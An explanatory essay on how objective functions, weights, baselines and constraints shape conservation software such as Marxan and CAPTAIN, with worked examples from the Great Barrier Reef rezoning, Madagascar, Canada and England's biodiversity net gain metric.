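# Specifying objectives for AI systems that make conservation and land-management decisions

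## What an objective is in conservation software

Conservation agencies, charities and governments cannot afford to look after every place and species they are responsible for, and many use software to help them choose. It helps planners pick land for nature reserves, decide which forests to thin before a fire, rank threatened species for funding and set how many animals people may hunt or catch each year. A few machines act without human approval, such as traps that identify feral cats and kill them.

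A program needs a score to compare one decision with another. The formula that produces the score is called the objective function, or objective for short. Whoever writes it must choose how to express the state of nature as a number, what past or imagined state to compare it with, and how much weight to give different species, places and human uses against each other. These choices can change which land gets protected even when everyone agrees on the facts.

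### The parts of a decision problem

The vocabulary comes from decision science, the study of how to choose well in pursuit of a stated aim. Game, Kareiva and Possingham (2013), in *Six Common Mistakes in Conservation Priority Setting*, list what priority setting needs: a set of possible actions, a model that links each action to its effects, an objective function that states what to maximize or minimize, and limits on resources. Resource limits, such as a budget, are one kind of constraint, a condition that every acceptable decision must meet. Another is a rule that a population must never fall below 500 animals. Game and colleagues had worked on conservation plans with agencies and charities, and the most common mistake they saw was defining the problem badly or not at all. They also insist that only actions can be priorities, because a list of important species without actions includes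 no costs and no estimate of what the money would achieve.

Suppose an agency has a budget of 6 (in millions, say) and three parcels of land are for sale.

| Parcel | Cost | Area | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 sq km | 8 ordinary species, none of them in B or C |
| B | 3 | 5 sq km | 5 ordinary species |
| C | 3 | 2 sq km | 3 of B's species, plus 1 found nowhere else |

The actions are purchases and the constraint is the budget. The model makes the crude assumption that whatever lives on a parcel survives there if the agency buys it. The agency can afford either parcel A alone or parcels B and C together.

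If the objective is to protect the most area, B and C are the better choice, with 7 sq km to A's 4. If it is to protect the most species, A is better, with 8 species to their 6, because three of C's species also live in B. But if the species found nowhere else counts as four ordinary ones, B and C score 5 + 4 = 9 and are better again, although the land hasn't changed. The 4 is a weight, a number that sets how much one species, place or goal counts relative to another. For any weight w, B and C score 5 + w against A's 8, so they are the better choice when w is more than 3.

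The agency could also make the unique species a constraint, accepting only plans that include it. It must then buy C and spend the remaining 3 on B. No number of ordinary species in A could outweigh the unique one, as they could if the agency used weights.

A person can solve this puzzle on paper, but 100 parcels allow more than 10³⁰ combinations, so planners use a computer to search them. This search for the best-scoring decision that meets the constraints is called optimization. Marxan, a long-established program for choosing protected areas, works this way. CAPTAIN, a newer program, uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns a decision rule by trying actions, usually in simulation, and receiving rewards.

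### From recognizing to acting

Much of the artificial intelligence used in conservation makes no decisions. *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation* (Xu, Rolf and colleagues, 2023) observes that a large part of the existing work extracts basic information, such as which animals appear in photographs or what type of land cover an area has. *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation* (Reynolds, Beery and colleagues, 2024) describes how 27 conservation scientists and AI specialists narrowed 104 ideas for the field to 21, including recognizing species and predicting biodiversity loss.

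Conservation software needs a conservation objective when it recommends an action, such as buying a particular parcel or cutting a quota to a given figure. A program that only labels photographs or predicts populations is trained to make as few errors as possible, and that target doesn't specify what anyone should do about a cat in a photograph or a population expected to halve in ten years. Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, complain that researchers have retreated from recommending actions and put their effort into better predictions, as though a manager who knows that a collapse is near will know what to do. A manager who then decides by rule of thumb still has an objective, even though it isn't written down.

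Most software that recommends actions is a decision-support tool. A person or body can accept or refuse its advice, which gives them a chance to catch an objective that leaves something out. Software that acts on its own removes that chance, and even simple recognition then involves a value judgement. Suppose the designers of a cat trap think killing the wrong animal is nine times as bad as letting a cat go. If p is the probability that the animal is a cat, the trap should fire only when p > 9(1 − p), or p > 0.9. If they think the two errors are equally bad, the threshold drops to 0.5, even if the recognition software is identical.

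In reinforcement learning, the software finds its own decision rule, but people still write the reward. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, trained a program on a simulated fishery. Each year the program observed the size of the fish stock, set a quota and received a reward based on the catch. Over many simulated years it adjusted its rule to raise the total reward. The program was not given the equations behind the fish population, yet across 100 test runs its total reward was indistinguishable from that of the mathematically optimal policy. It also left slightly more fish in the water than the optimal policy did. A conservationist might welcome that, but the reward counted only the catch, so living fish had value only as future catch. Managers who also wanted fish left for seabirds would have to include that in the reward.

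### Value choices inside the formula

The parcel example involved two of the choices. One is the biodiversity metric, a number that represents the state of nature in a place, such as a species count or the area of habitat multiplied by its condition. A metric can rise while nature stays the same. For example, Xu and colleagues point out that land classified as protected may lack both the money and the management needed to protect it.

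The other is the weight, and a formula can contain weights that nobody chose. Game and colleagues give an example from The Nature Conservancy, a large American charity, whose planners rated each habitat on size, condition and surroundings. They converted the ratings to numbers (very good 4, good 3.5, fair 2.5, poor 1) and averaged them. A habitat with two "goods" and a "poor" totals 8 and ranks above one with three "fairs", which totals 7.5. If "good" were worth 3 instead of 3.5, the order would reverse, with 7 against 7.5. No ecological fact makes "good" worth 3.5, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary number.

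Game and colleagues propose making the preference explicit. For a plan covering new projects in Africa, Game asked staff of the same charity to sketch curves showing how strongly features such as habitat fragmentation or the quality of a country's government should affect priority, and then turned the curves into equations. Decision analysts call this structured questioning elicitation. It often produces a utility function, a curve that gives the value people place on each level of an outcome, usually from 0 to 1. The staff's opinions still drove the result, but critics could now see and challenge them.

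How far ahead to look is also a value judgment. Reinforcement learning usually handles this with a discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that shrinks a reward for every year of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a benefit 50 years away keeps about 61 percent of its value. With 0.95 it keeps less than 8 percent, and a forest that takes a century to mature is hardly worth planting. The horizon matters a good deal in a second simulation by Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, in which an ecosystem was drifting towards collapse. The reward at each step was a benefit proportional to the ecosystem's condition, minus a cost that rose with the square of the effort spent on saving it. The trained program put in heavy effort at the start. It trailed a simple policy of steady effort for a long time but had overtaken it by about the 200th step, so an early evaluation would have favoured the steady policy. In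 3 of the 100 runs the ecosystem sank so low that the program stopped trying to save it. A reward that weighs the ecosystem's condition against cost allows that outcome, which a constraint against collapse might have prevented.

Nearly all conservation actions can fail, but Game and colleagues find that most priority-setting exercises leave out the chance of failure. In the parcel example, if the unique species has a weight of 4 but only an even chance of surviving in C after the purchase, the pair scores 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 on average, and A wins. At an 80 percent chance, the pair averages 8.2 and wins narrowly. A cautious agency might still prefer a certain 8 to a gamble between 5 and 9, but an agency that fears extinction above all would buy C at much worse odds, since the species may have no chance without the purchase.

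### Why more data cannot settle these choices

Better data would improve the agency's model, and sometimes that settles the disagreement. If a survey found three more ordinary species in C that live in neither A nor B, the pair would score highest at any positive weight, so nobody would need to agree on a weight. But no survey of the land can show whether the unique species ought to count as 2 or as 4. *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation* (2025) argues that conservation policy combines scientific predictions with ethical considerations, and that different ethical systems often support different decisions in the same case. Two people can accept the same forecast of how many cats a programme will kill and how many native mammals it will save, and still disagree about whether to start it.

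Researchers can collect data on values by asking people what they want, or by using inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from observed decisions to the reward that would explain them. Chapman and colleagues list inverse reinforcement learning among the useful techniques. But I think any such method helps with stating values only after someone has decided whose values to state. A reward inferred from past managers' decisions reproduces those managers' preferences, and a survey requires a list of people to ask and a rule for combining their answers. Chapman and colleagues report that disagreement over whose values the objective represents already keeps managers from adopting formal methods, and they do not expect better algorithms to remove it.

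### Baselines

Loss, recovery and gain all need a starting point, called the reference baseline. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) gives official counts of the fish species in the Songhua River at Harbin, in northeastern China. There were 79 in the 1970s, 56 in 1990 and 34 in 2000. By 2020, after the water had become cleaner and people had restocked the river, there were 64. That is 30 more species than in 2000 and 8 more than in 1990, but 15 fewer than in the 1970s. A program whose objective is to restore what a river has lost would send money to Harbin only if it used the 1970s baseline.

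A historical baseline is a past state, recorded at the time or reconstructed since, such as a count from the 1970s. A present-day baseline is the state of a place when the plan begins, so earlier losses are not counted. A modelled baseline is a state estimated by a model, such as the tree cover that a region's climate and soil could support. A counterfactual baseline is what would have happened without the action. Nobody can observe it, so analysts have to estimate it, often from similar places where nobody acted.

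The counterfactual kind can overturn a ranking by itself. If parcel A is a cliff that no one would build on or farm, its eight species will survive whether or not the agency buys it, so the purchase gains nothing.

### Shifting baseline syndrome

A baseline can also shift without anyone deciding to move it. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named this problem in a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (Pauly, 1995). He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as normal the stocks and species it found at the start of its career, and measures later change from there. Stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation begins work, and that generation takes the smaller stocks as normal. Pauly later extended the idea in The Solutions Journal from fisheries scientists to every generation and the world it grows up in. Shifting baseline syndrome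 is now the general name for this tendency, which leads people to overlook earlier losses.

Conservation software can take its standard for a healthy population from the first year of monitoring data, which becomes the default if the designers choose no other. Designers also ask experts and local people what a healthy population looks like, and the answers may depend on when those people began observing it.

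There is a fair amount of evidence for shifting baselines in people. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies that compared people of different ages or lengths of experience. Of 64 measures with a clear direction, 55 showed older people holding the higher baseline. For fisheries and other depleted resources, the figure was 22 of 23. Soga and Gaston counted the direction of results but could not measure the size of the effect, and they suspect that some fisheries studies with no clear result were never published. None of the studies followed the same people over time.

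Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) checked whether older people simply remember the past as better than it was. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, they compared 330 people's answers about changes in ten bird species with Britain's long-running bird counts. Older people's answers agreed with the counts significantly better than younger people's did. Older people were also more likely to see a need for action on three declining species, so losing the memory of past conditions seems to affect what people ask for as well as what they know.

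It is less clear whether shifting baseline syndrome affects the people who set targets. For *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021) interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England. Experience made no significant difference to their estimates of current or maximum numbers, or to the numbers they thought managers should aim for. The sample was small, but the researchers calculated that any effect found in a larger one would be too slight to matter much in practice. English birds are among the best-counted animals anywhere, and people who can look up the old numbers may have less need to remember them. Such records don't exist for most species and most countries.

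## Choosing protected areas with Marxan and CAPTAIN

Marxan is the most widely used program for planning protected areas. It grew out of Ian Ball's doctoral thesis at the University of Adelaide, and Ball and his supervisor, the ecologist Hugh Possingham, later helped adapt it for the Great Barrier Reef. The planner begins with a map divided into planning units, which can be squares, hexagons or natural areas such as river catchments. Each unit has a cost and a record of the species and habitats in it, and each species or habitat has a target, such as 30 percent of its area. Marxan searches for the set of units that meets the targets at the lowest total cost.

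Marxan treats protecting nature as a requirement and minimizes the cost of meeting it. The *Marxan User Manual* (Serra-Sogas, Kockel and colleagues, 2020) gives the practical reason that people are more likely to carry out a plan that costs less and disrupts fewer lives.

### Marxan's score

Marxan gives every possible plan a score, and lower is better:

score = Σᵢ xᵢcᵢ + b ΣᵢΣₕ xᵢ(1 − xₕ)vᵢₕ + Σⱼ FⱼRⱼH(sⱼ)(sⱼ/Tⱼ)

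The first sum is the cost of the plan. xᵢ equals 1 if the plan includes unit i and 0 if it doesn't, and cᵢ is the unit's cost. Planners decide what to count as a cost, such as the price of the land, the expense of managing it, or the income that fishers or farmers would lose.

The double sum measures the plan's outer boundary. The product xᵢ(1 − xₕ) equals 1 only when unit i is in the plan and unit h is out, so only borders between protected and unprotected units count. The number vᵢₕ is usually the length of the border the two units share. The multiplier b, called the boundary length modifier, sets how much extra cost the planner would accept for one compact reserve instead of several scattered ones. When b = 0, the shape of the reserves doesn't affect the total.

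The last sum is the penalty for missed targets. For species or habitat j, Tⱼ is the target and sⱼ is the shortfall. H(sⱼ) is 1 if there is a shortfall and 0 otherwise. Rⱼ is the estimated cost of meeting the target for j, and Fⱼ is a penalty factor that the planner chooses. Suppose the target is 2,000 hectares of coral and a plan includes 1,500, so it misses the target by a quarter. If R is 40 and F is 1, the penalty is 10. If the last 500 hectares would add more than 10 to the cost, the plan scores better without them. Planners who want every target met have to raise F until the penalty for any shortfall is greater than the cost of eliminating it.

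Serra-Sogas and colleagues work through a small example with three species and a target of one occurrence of each. The total to be minimized rises by 1 for each unit selected, 1 for each stretch of outer boundary, and 10 for each species missed.

| Plan | Cost of units | Boundary | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

Plan 3 is best because it covers all three species with two units. If it were not available, the program would recommend plan 2 over plan 1 at any penalty below 3, even though plan 2 leaves a species out.

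The penalty stops at zero, so exceeding a target doesn't improve a plan's score in Marxan, and whoever sets the target decides how much protection is enough for a species. If the target for a turtle is 30 percent of its nesting beaches, a plan that protects 60 percent scores no better than one that protects 30 percent, and it scores worse if the extra beaches cost anything.

### How the search works

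Marxan uses simulated annealing to search for a plan with a low score. *Lab 6*, an exercise from the university course ENV761, describes how the program starts with a random or user-defined set of units, changes it at random and calculates how each change affects the score. It keeps changes that lower the score. It also keeps some that raise it, often early in the search but rarely near the end.

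In the standard form of the method, the chance of keeping a change that raises the score by d is e^(−d/t), where t is a "temperature" that falls as the search proceeds. A change that raises the score by 2 has a 61 percent chance of being kept when t is 4 and less than a 2 percent chance when t is 0.5. The program accepts worse scores early on because a search that accepted only improvements would get stuck. For instance, to replace an expensive reserve with a cheaper one elsewhere, the program may first have to drop the expensive one and take the penalty for the species it held.

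Simulated annealing doesn't guarantee the best plan, though exact solvers can find it. Marxan users run the program many times and get a collection of good plans, along with a count of how often each unit appeared in them. Some planners trust the count more than any one plan. Jeff Ardron, who used Marxan for the Living Oceans Society, a Canadian charity, told MPA News, a newsletter about marine protected areas, that the society disregarded the "best solutions". It looked instead for places on the coast of British Columbia that turned up repeatedly over hundreds or thousands of runs with different reserve sizes and degrees of fragmentation.

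Biologists record more species near roads, towns and research stations because they spend more time there. Marxan treats those records as the true distribution, so it can favour well-studied places when selecting reserves, and more searching does not correct this bias. Planners can reduce the problem by modelling where species probably live, or by setting targets for habitats instead of species.

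### Targets and costs on the Great Barrier Reef

The rezoning of the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park in Australia, which took effect in 2004, is the best-known use of Marxan. The park covers 344,400 sq km. Before the rezoning, less than 5 percent of it was in no-take zones, where nobody may fish or collect. Most of these zones were on coral reefs or in the remote far north. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority (GBRMPA), the federal agency that runs the park, wanted to protect examples of every habitat. It worked with outside experts to divide the park into 70 bioregions, each with similar habitats and wildlife throughout.

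GBRMPA's *Biophysical Operational Principles* (2002) lists the targets that an independent committee of scientists recommended. No-take zones should include at least 20 percent of every bioregion, with exceptions for a few unusual ones. They should also include 10 percent of the shallow seagrass, about half of the most important habitat for dugongs (sea mammals that graze on seagrass) and about 30 of 115 known turtle sites. Most zones should be at least 20 km across. The committee expected the rules together to protect 25 to 30 percent of the park.

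The committee wrote that scientists knew too little about individual species to calculate how much protection the ecosystem needed, so it had no formula for the 20 percent figure. It described its figures as minimums, not ideal amounts. Published recommendations at the time generally ranged from closing 20 percent of the sea to fishing to closing 40 percent. A different committee could have defended 30 percent per bioregion on the same evidence, and the software would have found plans that met that target.

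The costs reflected how people used the reef. A second independent committee drew up four social, economic and cultural principles, including one that no-take zones should fit in with human activities as far as possible. According to GBRMPA's *Report on the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park zoning plan*, data on commercial fishing, tourism and recreation were essential in placing the zones. Planners tried to keep the zones away from the small areas where fishers concentrate because the catch is good.

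### What people changed by hand

Leanne Fernandes, who managed the rezoning, told MPA News that Marxan handled about 16,000 planning units and at least 20 datasets. Marxan provided a starting network, but much of the important information, such as which places recreational fishers valued, was known to people but not recorded in a database. Planners added this information by hand before they released a draft.

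Human planners also had to apply some of the committee's own rules themselves. PANORAMA's *Use and limitations of decision support systems/tools* explains that the software could not directly apply even a simple minimum size for reserves. It also sorted units only into "no-take" or "not", while the park has eight types of zone. The software was more useful for checking new options that planners drew, because it could quickly show how well each option met each objective.

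The public sent in more than 31,500 submissions over two rounds of consultation. The second round alone brought about 5,800 maps, according to GBRMPA's *The Representative Areas Programme*. *Reinventing residual reserves in the sea* (Devillers et al., 2015) reports that planners changed 27 percent of the no-take area between the 2003 draft and the final plan, which cut the plan's impact on trawling by a further 49 percent. Trawlers there drag nets mostly over soft seabed. The final plan still put more than 33 percent of the park into no-take zones, including at least 20 percent of each bioregion.

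This can be read as a success for the method, because the park's no-take area grew to about seven times its earlier size and trawlers lost little. Devillers and colleagues cite an estimate that the rezoning closed only 4.8 percent of the area trawled in 2003, and less than 1 percent of the area trawled more than once.

They also found that protection from trawling was greatest in the bioregions where boats had trawled least. In heavily trawled bioregions it stayed closer to the minimum, which left up to 78 percent of some bioregions open to trawling. Some bioregions stretch for hundreds of kilometres, and nobody knew whether the lightly trawled parts had the same animals as the parts where trawling continued. Lost fishing is the main cost of a marine reserve, but fishing is also the threat that the reserve is supposed to remove. An objective that minimizes cost will therefore tend to put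 reserves where they remove the least fishing. The 20 percent rule limited this by requiring some protection in every bioregion, but within each bioregion the zones could still go to the places that fishers wanted least.

### CAPTAIN's simulated world

Marxan normally produces a plan for a single point in time. But money arrives over several years, and land that was intact in the first year may be cleared by the fifth. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) presents CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial Intelligence), a system built to decide what to protect, and when, as the landscape changes.

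CAPTAIN learns in a simulated grid of cells that contain individual plants or animals of many species. Individuals die, others replace them, and offspring spread to nearby cells. Human disturbance, such as logging, increases over time. It raises death rates and reduces the number of individuals a cell can support, and some species are more sensitive to it than others. The climate also warms, which favours species that tolerate heat.

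The agent, the part of the program that makes decisions, receives only a summary of each block of 5 by 5 cells. The summary can include how many species no existing reserve covers, how many species are rare, and the cost of the block compared with the money left. In the most detailed version, the agent also receives population counts at every step. Its input never includes each species' sensitivity to disturbance, because ecologists would rarely know that for a real forest. Changes in population provide only indirect evidence of it.

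The agent acts by protecting a block, which reduces disturbance there to a low level and keeps it low, but doesn't stop climate change. In most experiments, the agent could protect one block per step for as long as its budget lasted. At the end it received a reward, usually based on which species had survived. *We built an AI tool to help set priorities for conservation* (Silvestro, 2024) compares this process to a video game that the agent has to play many times.

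A small neural network makes the choice by turning each block's summary into a probability of protecting that block. To train it, the program makes copies of the network with small random changes, runs a whole simulation with each copy, and shifts the network towards the changes that produced more reward. The network applies the same settings to every block, so a network trained on a small artificial map can rank places on a large real one.

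### Changing only the reward

Silvestro and colleagues compared the trained agent with a policy of protecting blocks at random in 250 simulations, which had the same budget but different species, climates and patterns of disturbance. When the reward was the number of surviving species, the agent saved on average 26 percent more species than the random policy and did better in 97.2 percent of the simulations.

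In one simulation, the agent protected ten of 100 blocks. It chose some with only moderate numbers of species because they held species that the other blocks lacked. Together the ten blocks contained 447 species, more than any of 10,000 random selections of ten. Only 421 species survived to the end of the simulation, because climate change wiped out some inside the reserves. A reward based on the number of species within reserves would not have reflected those losses.

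The researchers then trained agents with other rewards, leaving the monitoring and the budget as they were. One reward weighted each species by its commercial value, such as the price of its timber. The agent gave up many low-value species to save a few valuable ones, and species losses fell by only 10.9 percent compared with random choice. (Silvestro and colleagues express the first result as species saved and this one as losses avoided, so the gap between 26 and 10.9 is a rough guide.)

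A third agent was rewarded for the amount of land it protected. It protected 27.6 percent more cells than random choice did, but 13.6 percent more species died out. The losses varied widely between simulations, and neither the commercial reward nor the area reward differed statistically from random choice in the number of species lost. The area reward may therefore be no worse for species than random choice, but that is still a poor result for a conservation policy.

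Poorer data reduced the agent's performance much less than these changes of reward did. When the agent had only species lists with the kind of errors volunteers make, it still saved 24.9 percent more species than random choice. With one perfect survey at the start and none afterwards, it saved 20 percent more.

### Why an area target buys cheap land

The area result arises because every cell earns the same reward, so the best use of a fixed budget is to buy the cheapest cells. With a budget of 12, an agency can protect twelve remote hilltops that cost 1 each or four lowland forests that cost 3 each. An area objective scores the hilltops 12 and the forests 4, regardless of which species live there.

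Cheap land often needs little protection. In CAPTAIN's simulations, a cell's cost rises with human disturbance, so the cheapest cells are the least disturbed. Protecting them changes little at first, while species in the expensive cells continue to decline. Cheap cells may also resemble each other, in which case protecting more of them adds few new species.

Australia's national marine reserves show the same pattern. Devillers and colleagues looked at fish catches in the 11 years before the country announced a large expansion of the reserves in 2012. Catches were 5.6 to 13.9 times lower in the places chosen for reserves than in the places left open. No-take zones covered about 20 percent of the abyssal plain, the deep sea floor, but only 3.1 percent of the continental shelf, where most of the pressure is. Devillers and colleagues call such reserves "residual" because they occupy what other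 users leave over.

This matters for the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, under which countries aim to protect 30 percent of land and sea by 2030. Silvestro and colleagues warn that focusing on area could encourage governments to choose land that nobody else wants. The target also calls for places of particular importance for biodiversity and for networks of protected areas that represent different ecosystems. But a percentage is much easier to report, and a government short of money can reach 30 percent most cheaply with deserts, ice and deep water.

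Planners can make an area target harder to satisfy in this way by dividing it up, as the Great Barrier Reef committee did when it set a target of 20 percent for each bioregion. They can also replace the area target with an estimate of what protection would prevent. That requires a counterfactual baseline, which a simulation supplies automatically but a real agency has to estimate.

### How fair is the comparison with Marxan?

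Silvestro and colleagues also tested CAPTAIN against Marxan in simulations. In the first test, both programs had to spend the whole budget in one step. CAPTAIN lost fewer species in 64 percent of the 250 simulations, and the average improvement was 9.2 percent. In the second test, both could add one block at a time, and CAPTAIN received new monitoring data at every step. CAPTAIN did better in 77.2 percent of these simulations and lost 18.5 percent fewer species on average.

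The design of these tests favoured CAPTAIN. The researchers measured success by the number of species lost, which CAPTAIN had trained to minimize in simulated worlds of the same kind. Marxan's default objective is to find the cheapest plan that meets a set of targets, and its formula does not include extinction, future disturbance or a species' sensitivity to disturbance. The researchers had to add a spending limit to Marxan before they could compare the two. Somewhat surprisingly, Marxan still did at least as well as CAPTAIN in 36 percent of the one-step simulations. The tests show that an objective aimed at survival saves more species than one aimed at representation, but they are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is the better way to search.

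A test on real data from Madagascar came closer to Marxan's usual job. It divided the island into 22,394 units of 5 by 5 km and used maps of 1,517 tree species found only there. The aim was to protect at least 10 percent of every species' range with a budget for at most 10 percent of the units. The maps showed where each species could live but didn't account for forest people had already cleared, so the researchers made 50 versions of the data in which species were randomly missing from disturbed units. CAPTAIN met all 1,517 targets in 68 percent of the versions, while Marxan did so in at most 2 percent, with or without a boundary term. The median share of a species' range inside the reserves was 22 percent with CAPTAIN and 14 percent with Marxan.

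The difference in medians partly reflects the two objectives. Marxan's score gets worse with every extra unit of cost and does not improve when a plan exceeds a target, so a plan with large surpluses scores poorly.

The gap in met targets is harder to explain away. CAPTAIN's results show that plans meeting every target existed for at least 68 percent of the versions, yet Marxan nearly always missed them. Marxan's settings may explain part of the gap. Each run tried a million changes, only about 45 per unit on the map, although the researchers kept the best of 100 runs. Marxan also adds up its penalties, so a plan that falls slightly short for one tree species can score very well, whereas the test counted it as a failure. An exact solver would have been a stronger comparison, but Silvestro and colleagues compared CAPTAIN only with Marxan, random choice and a simple rule that favoured blocks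 with many species.

CAPTAIN had trained only in artificial worlds before this test, so its performance on real maps is impressive. But the test measured only how much of each species' range fell inside the reserves, not whether the plans would keep more trees alive in Madagascar. Silvestro (2024) adds that people should decide questions of cultural value and how to share resources fairly. A later proposal responds to that concern by bringing human feedback into CAPTAIN.

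### Carbon, species and the trade-off curve

CAPTAIN's developers have extended it from protecting land to restoring it. *Using artificial intelligence to optimize ecological restoration for climate and biodiversity* (2025) describes a version that pursues several goals at once, chiefly storing carbon and helping threatened species. In simulations, even a low or moderate emphasis on biodiversity changed which places the program chose. Threatened species gained disproportionately, with a relatively small loss of carbon storage.

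A trade-off curve makes this kind of result easier to see. Here are five restoration plans that cost the same, with invented scores out of 100.

| Plan | Carbon | Threatened species |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 40 |
| Q | 94 | 75 |
| R | 80 | 92 |
| S | 60 | 100 |
| T | 85 | 70 |

Nobody who cares about both carbon and species should choose T, because Q is better on both. None of the other four plans is better than another on both goals. These four form the Pareto front, a curve on a graph of the two goals, where switching to a plan that does better on one goal always means doing worse on the other.

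Let w be the weight on species, so that a plan's total is (1 − w) × carbon + w × species. P has the highest total when w is below about 0.15. Between about 0.15 and 0.45, the best plan is Q, which scores 6 points lower than P on carbon and 35 higher on species. Moving from Q to R loses 14 points of carbon and gains 17 of species, and moving from R to S loses 20 and gains only 8. The restoration simulations found the same pattern, in which the first small concession to biodiversity gains a lot and later ones gain less.

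Using weights can also exclude good plans. Suppose a sixth plan scores 97 for carbon and 55 for species. No other plan beats it on both, so it belongs on the front, but at every value of w, either P or Q has a higher total. A planner could find it by setting a constraint, such as a carbon score of at least 95, and then choosing the plan with the highest species score.

Marxan users draw similar curves when they choose the boundary length modifier. As CRAN's *Calibrating trade-offs tutorial* explains, they typically produce a set of plans with different settings, measure each plan on every criterion, and pick the one with the best balance. Planners can see from the curve what they would give up with each choice, but they must still decide whether 14 points of carbon are worth 17 points of species.

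Markets offer one possible answer. Companies already pay for restoration by buying carbon credits, and some now buy biodiversity credits too. In the invented example, a landowner who moves from P to Q has 6 fewer units of carbon to sell and 35 more units of biodiversity, so the move pays if a biodiversity unit sells for more than about 17 percent of the price of a carbon unit. *Using artificial intelligence to optimize ecological restoration for climate and biodiversity* proposes valuing biodiversity credits relative to carbon credits and selling the two together. It applies the method to plants in the Atlantic Forest of eastern South America and suggests that the extra income could pay for restoration in areas that investors had ruled out. Such a price reflects what buyers will pay and how the land responds.

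### Planning for 30 percent of Canada

Canada protects about 14 percent of its land and water and has promised to reach 30 percent by 2030. In *Maximizing Nature-based Solutions using Artificial Intelligence*, Alejo, Luers and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose places across the country for protection and restoration. The 30 percent target was a limit on area, not the agent's reward. Within that limit, the agent looked for the places that would do the most for biodiversity, carbon and water.

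Sustainability in the Digital Age's *AI-driven study maps Canada's best opportunities for conservation and restoration* (2026) describes six scenarios, three for protection and three for restoration. The best protection scenario combined threatened species with "irrecoverable" carbon, which soils and plants could not take up again by 2050 if they lost it. Compared with Canada's existing protected areas, this scenario improved the coverage of threatened species, the total number of species covered, the condition of ecosystems and the stability of surface water. Carbon and wildlife goals conflicted less than one might expect from the restoration work, because many places that scored well in more than one scenario were forests with large stores of irrecoverable carbon.

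Restoration was harder because Canada would have to restore farmland and urban areas to reach 30 percent, as well as the damaged forests in the north and west, which could recover fairly quickly with better management. The study found that mining was the fastest-growing pressure on the selected places.

The framework leaves out projections of climate change and doesn't fully count the cost of converting land or the economic effects on local people. Its maps therefore avoid the bias towards cheap land, but they also leave out most of what miners, farmers and foresters would have to give up. On the Great Barrier Reef, negotiations over such losses helped to change more than a quarter of the draft no-take area.

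## England's biodiversity metric for development sites

Marxan and CAPTAIN help planners choose land to protect. England's biodiversity metric scores land that people are about to build on. Under the Environment Act 2021, most new developments must leave biodiversity at least 10 percent higher than before, a policy called biodiversity net gain. A developer can improve habitat on the site, pay for improvements elsewhere or, as a last resort, buy credits from the government. The council must approve a plan for the gain before building starts, and someone must normally look after the habitat for at least 30 years. The requirement began on 12 February 2024 and doesn't cover applications made before then, according to the official guidance *Biodiversity net gain exempt developments*. The University of Cambridge estimated that the market in biodiversity credits would be worth £135 million to £274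 million a year.

The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) defines the biodiversity units to which the 10 percent rule applies. Developers must calculate these units with an official spreadsheet.

### The formula

Defra's *Statutory biodiversity metric (including small sites)* (2023) gives the formula for habitat that is already there:

units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

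Area is in hectares. Distinctiveness depends on the habitat type, including its rarity and how many species it tends to hold. Condition is the state of the particular patch. Strategic significance adds as much as 15 percent for habitat in a place that a local plan has identified for that habitat.

For habitat that the developer promises to create, the formula multiplies the result by two more numbers, one for difficulty and one for delay. Habitat outside the site also gets a multiplier for distance.

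| Factor | Official values |
|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | very high 8, high 6, medium 4, low 2, very low 0 |
| Condition | good 3, fairly good 2.5, moderate 2, fairly poor 1.5, poor 1 |
| Strategic significance | high 1.15, medium 1.10, low 1 |
| Difficulty | low 1, medium 0.67, high 0.33, very high 0.1 |
| Delay | 5 years 0.837, 10 years 0.700, 20 years 0.490, over 30 years 0.320 |
| Distance | same council or natural region 1, neighbouring one 0.75, further away 0.5 |

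The delay multiplier is a discount factor that falls by 3.5 percent a year, a rate Defra took from the Treasury's guide to public spending. It stops falling at 0.320, so even the slowest-developing habitats keep about a third of their value.

If a developer improves existing habitat, the difficulty and delay multipliers reduce only the improvement, since the rest already exists. Hedgerows and watercourses have their own units, measured by length, and a surplus of one kind of unit cannot offset a shortage of another. Trading rules act as additional constraints. A developer who destroys a habitat of high distinctiveness must replace it with the same habitat, while low-distinctiveness habitat can be replaced with any habitat in the same band or a higher one. These rules apply only up to no net loss, so the extra 10 percent can come from any habitat measured in the same kind of unit.

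### A three-hectare site

Suppose a builder buys 2 hectares of wheat and 1 hectare of modified grassland, the species-poor grass of most pastures and playing fields. Both have a distinctiveness score of 2. Cereal crops have a fixed condition score of 1, and the grassland is in moderate condition, which scores 2. The site starts with 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 units from the wheat and 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 from the grassland. That makes 8 in all, and the builder must reach 8.8, an increase of 10%.

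Houses and roads will cover the grassland and half of the wheat, and these sealed surfaces score 0. The builder promises to turn the remaining hectare of wheat into "other neutral grassland", a type with more flowers, which has a distinctiveness of 4 and a difficulty multiplier of 1. Defra allows five years for it to reach moderate condition and ten to reach good condition.

| Promise for the new grassland | Calculation | Units | Change |
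|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate condition | 4 × 2 × 0.837 | 6.70 | −16% |
| Good condition | 4 × 3 × 0.700 | 8.40 | +5% |
| Good condition, where the local plan asks for it | 4 × 3 × 0.700 × 1.15 | 9.66 | +21% |

In every row, the houses are the same and the vegetated land falls from 3 hectares to 1. The first plan fails and the third passes comfortably because of a more ambitious promise and a line on a map.

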